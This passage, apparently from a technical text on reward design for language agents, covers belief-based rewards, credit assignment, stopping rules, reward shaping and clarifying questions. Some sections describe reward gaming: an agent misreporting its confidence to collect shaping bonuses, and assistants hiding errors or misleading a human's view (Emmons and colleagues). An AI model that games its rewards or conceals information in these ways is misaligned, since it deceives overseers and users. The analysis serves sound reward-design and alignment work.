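Computing entropy requires a belief, which most language agents do not calculate. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, show that a simpler reward can approximate it. The agent guesses the hidden fact and receives 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it always makes the most likely guess, its expected reward is the largest probability in its belief, max b. For n possible answers,

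0 ≤ −H(b) − [max b − ln(e + n − 1)] ≤ ln(e + n − 1) − 1.

The term ln(e + n − 1) inside the brackets is the same for every belief, so it does not affect which action is best. The lower bound holds because the expected reward for any fixed guess is a straight line when plotted against the belief. Negative entropy curves upwards, and after the constant shift each line touches it from below.

For a question with two answers, the error is at most 0.31. With 50 answers it can reach 2.9, which is a weak guarantee because the entropy never exceeds 3.9. Giving the agent more ways to answer, such as abstaining for a fixed reward, adds lines and reduces the error. With a line for every possible belief, the reward becomes ln q, where q is the probability the agent gave to the true answer. The agent maximises its expected reward by reporting its actual belief, and the expected reward is then exactly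 −H(b).

On average, the simple version gives no reward for evidence that leaves the best guess unchanged, such as a page that moves the agent's belief in that guess from 80 per cent to either 85 or 70 per cent. This is true even if several such pages together would settle the question.

Satsangi and colleagues used prediction rewards to track shoppers in a mall. One network chose which of ten cameras to check, and another predicted the shopper's position. The first network received a reward of 1 whenever the prediction was right. This worked better than choosing cameras at random or rewarding the first network for finding a camera that showed the shopper. Training required the shoppers' true positions. Similarly, scoring a refund agent's predictions would require ledger entries.

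Their agents received a reward at every step of a fixed-length episode. If an agent can decide when to stop, the same reward encourages it to keep going after it knows the answer. A single prediction reward at the end avoids this.

### Credit for each question

The agent in Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, plays Twenty Questions and gets a reward whenever its own belief moves towards the truth. After each answer, the researchers measure the probability bₜ that the model assigns to the secret word. The reward for the turn is

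rₜ = outcome + λ max(ln bₜ − ln bₜ₋₁, 0) + penalties,

where the penalties cover repeated questions, wrong formatting and the number of turns. Unlike negative entropy, this reward does not pay for certainty about a wrong answer. A 4-billion-parameter model found the word in 33.7 per cent of games, compared with 24.4 per cent after training on outcomes and 13.3 per cent before either. Values of λ between 0.05 and 0.1 worked best, and learning collapsed when λ was too high.

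The maximum in the formula means the agent isn't penalized when its belief in the truth temporarily falls. But if the belief drops from 50 to 25 per cent and then recovers, the agent earns 0.69λ even though its belief is no higher than before. Auzina and colleagues report no such cycling, and their agents repeated fewer questions and finished sooner.

*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) proves that no formula can recover the right credit for a question from the episode's total reward alone if episodes with the same total contain decisions of different quality. For example, two agents may both earn 0.95 when one reads the ledger and repairs a missing refund, while the other wastes the same effort reloading the page and is lucky that the refund exists.

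In their main test, an agent has ten turns to identify a secret number by asking about its properties. If Cₜ is the set of numbers still possible, the main reward for a question is the share it rules out:

rₜ = (|Cₜ| − |Cₜ₊₁|) / |Cₜ|.

ECHO plays several games with the same secret and compares each question's reward with the average for the same turn in the other games. The baseline adds up the same rewards and gives every question in a game the same credit.

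| Agent | Found the number | New questions that ruled out nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 8.0% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, credit for the whole game | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, credit per question (ECHO) | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no special training | 43.1% | 25.4% |

Both trained agents had the same rewards, so the difference between them comes from how credit was divided. This difference is clearer evidence for crediting each question than the Twenty Questions result, where the reward also changed.

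The number game suits this method unusually well because a program can list exactly which numbers remain. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that no such list exists for a medical diagnosis or a web search, and that their agents might ask real people too many questions. They also tested a building game without an exact list, where they rewarded the agent for progress on the structure. In that game, a trained 7-billion-parameter model completed more structures than Claude Sonnet 5.

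ECHO gives a question no credit for making later questions better. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains agents to question users, adds an estimate of the value of the rest of the conversation. It also subtracts a penalty for a question that reveals nothing, and caps the reward for the information in any one answer so that a single lucky question does not dominate training.

### When to stop searching

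A fixed penalty per look prevents endless searching, as long as the agent can judge what it still lacks. *SeekerGym*, a benchmark by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), tests both searching and this judgment. Agents search for all the passages of a hidden article, and the reward is the share they find. Searching carries no penalty, so the agent has no reason to stop before its budget runs out.

The benchmark has an optional bonus that divides the score by γ for every unused step. With γ = 0.95, an agent that has found 40 per cent of the passages and stops ten steps early would score 0.67. If it used those ten steps instead, it would have to find 67 per cent of the passages to get the same score, so even a discount that looks mild can reward an agent for giving up.

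Kim and colleagues instead propose asking the agent to estimate how complete its search is, then subtracting a margin for error. They set the margin by comparing such estimates with the actual completeness on other articles, so that it covers the error 90 per cent of the time. The search stops once the corrected estimate reaches a chosen target. The best agents found only 42.5 per cent of the passages in Wikipedia articles and 29.2 per cent in machine learning surveys, so a high target would often keep them searching until the budget ran out.

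### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A bonus can encourage useful steps without changing which policy is best if it has a particular form. Let Φ, called the potential, be a fixed function of the belief. When the belief changes from b to b′, the agent receives

F = γΦ(b′) − Φ(b).

This is potential-based shaping. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, and the return changes from G to

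G′ = G + γᵀΦ(b_T) − Φ(b₀).

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives this formula for visible states, and *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) applies such bonuses to beliefs. Every policy starts from the same belief b₀, so its potential Φ(b₀) doesn't affect how the policies rank. But the final belief depends on what the agent did, as *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out, so the designer has to set the potential to zero when the episode ends.

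With Φ = −H and γ = 1, the bonuses in the refund task are:

| Event | Stop after "success" | Look, then stop |
|---|---|---|
| The page shows "success" | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| The agent reads the record | none | 0.36 |
| The episode ends and the potential becomes 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without the correction at the end, the agent would earn an extra 0.36 for looking, so it would accept a penalty of up to 0.59 for a look worth 0.23.

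The equal totals also limit what shaping can do. A method that compares the total rewards of whole episodes, as GRPO usually does, subtracts the 0.50 along with the group average, so the bonus has no effect. Shaping can help methods that estimate the value of each step, because the agent gets the 0.36 as soon as it reads the record. But a method that credits each step only with its own immediate reward would also give the agent 0.36 for stopping while uncertain. If the main reward is for the confirmation page, skipping the look remains the best policy with any correctly shaped bonus, and the designer has to change the main reward to fix that.

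The potential may change during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), so a designer can keep improving the belief estimate. Some bonuses, such as one based on the number of different pages visited, depend on everything the agent has seen across all training episodes. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the final policy is safe with these bonuses if the potential is bounded and never decreases.

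### If the agent reports its own belief

The cancellation assumes that the belief follows from the history by a fixed rule. If the agent states its own belief, the statement is an action that it can choose to earn the bonus. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that when the potential depends on the action, it shifts the values of actions by different amounts, so the best policy can change unless the agent corrects for this.

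If the designer computes −H from the agent's reports and forgets the correction at the end, the agent can claim to be 100 per cent sure and collect the full bonus without looking at anything. With the correction, the total bonus equals the entropy of the first report. An honest first report of 80 per cent earns 0.50, but a claim of 50 per cent earns 0.69, so the agent learns to understate its initial confidence. Fixing the starting belief in advance removes this incentive, but then the reports cannot affect the total.

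A designer who wants honest reports can reward them with the score ln q at the end of the episode. After a "success" page, an agent that honestly reports 88 per cent scores −0.36 on average, while one that claims 99 per cent scores −0.54. The score also makes looking more valuable, because a look raises the expected score to 0. This distortion is small at a weight of 0.1, where the most reward an agent should give up for a look rises from 0.23 to 0.27.

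The grader can also compute the belief itself. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a program works out what the answer to the agent's question would be for each possible target. It then gives more weight to targets that match the actual answer and less to those that contradict it, with unclear cases in between. The agent can therefore influence the belief only through its questions. But as with the reloaded status page, repeating a question would count the same evidence twice unless the program ignores repeats.

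### Finding the missing ability

Before adding any bonus, a designer can test whether the agent is able to use the payment record by putting it in the agent's context. If the agent still doesn't fix missing refunds, it cannot yet use the evidence, and a reward for looking would only make it open the record more often. Training on episodes that always include the record would address this, since c is then 1 and the signal for using the record is as strong as possible.

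If the agent repairs the refunds when it sees the record but rarely opens it, rewarding each look is more likely to help. The designer can then repeat the "Unknown" test by making the record unreadable in some episodes. If some refunds were missing and repairable, but the agent gets just as many into the ledger whether or not the record is readable, it is opening the record without using it.

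## Instructions that leave out what the user wants

An agent can look up whether a refund exists, but there may be no record of what the customer wanted. A designer can treat the customer's wish as another hidden part of the state, a parameter θ that stays fixed during the episode. The reward then becomes R(s, a; θ), so the same action on the same database can be right for one customer and wrong for another. The instruction is an observation that gives the agent evidence about θ, often incomplete.

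### One request, two orders

Suppose a customer has two open orders, a lamp ordered today and a kettle ordered last week, and writes "Cancel my order." Before reading the message, the agent considers it equally likely that the customer wants to cancel either one. Seventy per cent of customers who want to cancel their latest order write "my order" without naming the item, as do 30 per cent of those who want to cancel an older one. By Bayes' rule, the probability is 0.7 that this customer means the lamp and 0.3 that they mean the kettle.

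The agent gets a reward of +1 for cancelling the right order and −1 for cancelling the wrong one. Each question it asks subtracts 0.1 from the reward, to account for the customer's time, and always gets a true answer.

| Plan | Customer means the lamp (70%) | Customer means the kettle (30%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the lamp | +1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Cancel the kettle | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
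| Ask, then cancel | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the agent has confidence p in the more likely reading, guessing is worth 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.9 only if p is above 95 per cent. This is the same value-of-information calculation as before, except that the information would come from the customer instead of the ledger.

Unlike a ledger, a customer can also object afterwards. If the agent can restore a wrongly cancelled order, and having to complain reduces the outcome's value to the customer by 0.2, guessing is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, slightly more than asking. Guessing is better as long as the reduction is less than a third of a point. If the lamp was the last one in stock, the agent can't restore the order and should ask first.

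In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an agent that asks the user a question only if the expected reward from asking, minus a penalty for the burden on the user, is higher than the expected reward from acting at once. To estimate these rewards, a language model lists and weights the user's possible intentions, then simulates the user's answers to several candidate questions. The team tested the agent on cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. For users it had no examples of, the agent satisfied 56 per cent of the preferences, compared with about 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

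In a separate question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed simulated users to correct wrong answers. Their agent then needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. Reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as they spent more effort on reasoning, so an agent does not learn when to ask just by thinking longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, and nobody has tested it with real users.

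### Removing details from long tasks

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much agents lose when an instruction omits something they need. They started with complete tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (using many software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated firm) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real code). A language model split each instruction into pieces of information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. It rated each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it was and for how easily an agent could guess it, and ranked the pieces by

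priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The model then deleted one or two pieces. Pu and colleagues ran agents on the shortened task to see what each deletion did. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably filled it in. They discarded instructions that had become a different but complete task, such as "Find all users" when the original asked for users aged 18 to 34. The final set has 285 shortened tasks.

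Some agents also had a tool for questioning a simulated user, who knew the original instruction but answered only questions about the deleted pieces. The table shows the share of MCP-Atlas tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Complete instruction | Details removed | Details removed, agent can ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
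| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The size of the drop partly reflects Pu and colleagues' decisions to keep only tasks that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could solve and to make half of the gaps outcome-critical. The recovery is more informative. Asking the simulated user questions recovered between 43 and 67 per cent of the loss, even though that user could supply everything that was missing.

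Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of attempts and its score rose from 69 to 91 per cent, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent and its score stayed at 79. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87 per cent of attempts but gained only 6.5 points. A language-model judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38 per cent of the attempts in which it asked.

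Pu and colleagues also changed what the prompt told Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. Without questions, the agent passed 39.3 per cent of the checkpoints in the MCP-Atlas tasks. The table shows how many questions it asked in 300 attempts, and how much they helped:

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Gain in checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | +25.6 points |
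| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | +23.8 points |
| Nothing | 186 | +23.3 points |
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | +16.7 points |

Increasing the number of questions from 124 to 186 added 6.6 points, but the next 80 questions added only 2.3. The agent also adjusted to the task, asking 0.99 questions per attempt when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was benign and the user was very busy. A designer whose users differ in how much they mind questions should state the penalty for asking in the prompt as well as applying it in the reward, because an agent that cannot see the penalty can only learn one rate of asking for all users.

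### The gaps that agents do not notice

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 tasks. They removed the goal, the context or the constraints, and scored completion and compliance separately. The grader always applied the original constraints, even if the agent had never received them. These are averages over five models, each running in four different software frameworks:

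| What the instruction omits | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Missing constraints are harder for an agent to notice than a missing goal, because the task still looks complete without them. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by substituting results from the complete instruction whenever an agent had asked. Answers would add an estimated 24.1 points when the goal is missing but only 3.2 when the constraints are missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints.

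### Scoring what users leave unsaid

Users leave some requirements out because they expect any sensible assistant to work them out. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, wrote 205 phone scenarios with four kinds of unstated requirement:

- inferring a goal from the situation, such as letting emergency contacts through when the user silences the phone;
- avoiding irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a file;
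- protecting privacy, such as removing internal comments on pricing before forwarding an email to a supplier;
- adapting to a user's needs, such as larger text for someone with impaired vision.

In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. Connecting the AirPods is not enough. In stereo each person would hear only one channel, and the phone's balance setting favours the right ear. The agent can discover both facts by reading the audio settings. The grader checks four conditions:

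1. The colleague's AirPods are paired and connected.
2. Mono audio is on.
3. The balance is between 0.45 and 0.55, where 0.5 is the centre.
4. The podcast is playing through those AirPods.

Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to restart it. An agent that only connects the AirPods meets two of the four conditions and fails the scenario.

This turns a vague expectation into facts that a grader can look up. Other scenarios require one action before another, such as checking for a backup before deleting a file, or forbid an action altogether. Even concrete checks can contain mistakes. As written, the fourth condition compares the connected device's name with its identification code, so a program that applied it literally would fail an agent that did everything right. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter use a language model as the grader, which may still apply the condition as intended.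 A designer can catch such errors by running the grader on a solution known to be correct.

The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every condition in 48.3 per cent of scenarios. Its successors may do better. The figure is weak evidence of how well models handle everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Runs that met only some of the conditions often failed because the model acted without first examining the situation.

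The agents could not ask the user anything, which is fair only if they can find the requirement some other way. Two experts therefore had to confirm that each requirement was discoverable and that users would generally expect it. The same applies to the two orders. If the kettle has already shipped and the shop can't cancel it, the agent can answer the question from the order record, and should check there before asking the customer.

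### Assistance games

The customer has so far only answered questions or made corrections, but people also act on what an agent shows them. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistance game as one in which a human and an assistant act to maximise a shared reward whose parameters only the human knows. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study the version in which neither player sees the whole state. It extends the POMDP as follows:

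- Both players have their own actions, aᴴ for the human and aᴬ for the assistant.
- Both have their own observations, which follow the joint distribution O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ).
- The starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ) also draws θ, which only the human sees.
- Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ).

Because the human has to act on the evidence, hiding an error can hurt the assistant too. In one example, an assistant installs CUDA with logging off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 to both of them if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and both get 0. With logging on, the human runs it only if the installation succeeded, and both get 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, whereas in the earlier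 CUDA example the assistant could be rewarded for hiding them because the evaluators had mistaken beliefs.

### When a helpful assistant hides something

Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if some other action has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gives the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could turn it into the other, for example by deleting a line, but couldn't do the reverse. Even an assistant that shares the human's goals perfectly can have three reasons to interfere.

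An assistant may hide information from a human to pass on what it knows. For example, a human wants to install one of several available versions of CUDA. Only the assistant knows which versions work with the other software, and it can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. Each removal destroys information on its own, but a human who knows the policy learns from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies for the human and the assistant avoids interfering with what the human sees if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send the human messages freely.

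An assistant may mislead a human to find out what the human wants. Suppose a human chooses between two computers for a job, and the assistant will later have to choose one on the human's behalf. The human cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and slightly about the brand. Today both computers are the ordinary kind, so if the assistant shows both accurately, the human's choice reveals only the brand preference. If the assistant makes one look like a graphics computer, it misleads the human today but learns the preference that matters later.

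The human could signal the stronger preference through today's choice, for example by picking the left machine to mean "graphics". But the two would have to agree on that code beforehand, and the human might have to accept the less preferred brand. If the human can tell the assistant which kind of machine to prefer, neither the code nor the false display is necessary. Emmons and colleagues prove that with free communication in both directions, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes and the human takes the display at face value. Messages from the assistant alone are not enough, because only the human has the missing information.

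**To make a decision easier.** A human has to choose between two command options. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which option is better, so it is worth 4 on average. Suppose the human chooses noisily, like the evaluators in the section on human feedback, with β = 1. The average results are

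- summary: 4 × σ(4) ≈ 3.93;
- manual: ½ × 1 × σ(1) + ½ × 7 × σ(7) ≈ 3.86.

The manual does worse because the human often picks the wrong option when the difference is only 1. A message channel does not prevent these mistakes, because neither player has private information to send.

The proofs assume that messages take no time or effort and that both sides understand them. Real messages take time and people misread them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can chat. A correct shared reward therefore does not guarantee that the agent shows the user everything. A designer who wants the user to have access to everything can forbid the agent from altering or filtering displays without telling the user, and let users open the full version.

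### What each scoring rule teaches

A designer who trains an agent on ambiguous requests can score it against the one reading that the customer had in mind, accept any reasonable reading, or pay it for asking. For the two orders, with a bonus of 0.3 for a question, the measured rewards are:

| Scoring rule | Cancel the lamp | Ask first | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's actual reading | 0.4 | 0.9 | Ask unless more than 95% sure |
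| Any reasonable reading | 1.0 | 0.9 | Never ask |
| Actual reading plus a bonus for asking | 0.4 | 1.2 | Always ask |

Scoring the agent against what the customer meant gives it the right incentive if it can find that out from the customer or the records. If it can't, it learns to act on whichever meaning is most common in training. For example, if customers in training usually mean their newest order, the agent would keep cancelling the newest order at a company whose customers usually mean the oldest. In group-based training, the agent learns nothing from a requirement that no attempt satisfies, like the missing constraints in AM-Bench, because every attempt gets the same reward. If a few cautious attempts satisfy the requirement by chance, the agent may learn to avoid actions that are acceptable elsewhere.

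A reward can accept any reasonable reading of a request when the user doesn't mind which one the agent picks. If the user does mind, this reward gives the agent no reason to find out which reading is meant, and the agent will prefer the one that is easiest to carry out. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) offers an alternative for questions with several possible answers, in which the model lists the readings with an answer to each. The model is rewarded for covering all valid answers when the request is ambiguous and for not inventing extra ones when it is clear. This saves the user a round of questions, but it doesn't work for an action such as cancelling one of two orders, because the agent can't cancel both and let the customer choose.

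A bonus for asking can help an agent that hardly ever asks. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about financial tables. They added two rewards to the score for the final answer:

- An information reward measures how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer. A frozen copy of the model computes it, so training the agent cannot change the yardstick.
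- A timing reward is +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and −0.3 for failing to. It is −0.3 for asking about a clear query and 0 for answering one directly.

| Rewards added | Answer score (F1) | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Timing only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

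The timing reward mostly determined how often the model asked questions, and the information reward made those questions more useful. But only 16 per cent of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so about 61 per cent of the queries on which the fully trained model asks something are clear. The answer score does not account for the time users spend on these questions. The timing reward also requires someone to label each training query as ambiguous or clear.

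How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure by itself. *CLEAT* (2026) also scores whether the agent was right to ask or not to ask, and finds that methods with similar asking rates can differ substantially on this score. The content of the questions matters too, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) bases its reward for software tasks on which missing information is most valuable and which questions users can answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way matched GPT-5's performance with 41 per cent fewer questions.

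In the order example, any unconditional bonus of 0.1 or more for asking a question cancels the penalty for asking it and makes the agent ask even when it is certain. If the agent can already use the answers, it is usually enough to score it against what the customer meant and subtract a realistic penalty for each question.

### When to write a fuller instruction

A spending limit or a ban on opening certain files should go in the instruction, because the company already knows the rule, the agent may have no way to discover it, and agents rarely ask about constraints. Training an agent to guess such rules is slower and less reliable than stating them. Huang and colleagues recommend stating the permitted actions and data first, then the required result, then the inputs.

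Whether to request more detail from every user depends on how much the request inconveniences them and how often their messages would otherwise be ambiguous. Suppose a form makes each customer pick an order from a list, which carries a penalty of 0.02 per customer. If a share q of messages would otherwise be as ambiguous as "Cancel my order", an agent that asks in those cases incurs an average penalty of 0.1q, while one that guesses incurs 0.6q. The form is better than a guessing agent once about 3 per cent of messages are ambiguous, but better than an asking agent only above 20 per cent.

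Users can't always supply the detail in advance. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied 176 queries that three junior researchers had put to a research agent and then made more specific after reading its answer. The original query lacked a limit on scope, such as a time period, in 45 per cent of cases, a precise technical term in 37 per cent, and a preference about the answer in 33 per cent. When Wen, Dong and colleagues removed such details from benchmark queries, three research agents mostly answered without detecting the gaps. Missing scope and terminology did more damage than missing preferences. A form could have a space for a time period, but someone new to a field may not know the right term until they have seen a first answer. In such cases, a short draft that the user can correct may be a better way to learn θ than a longer form or a list of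 questions.
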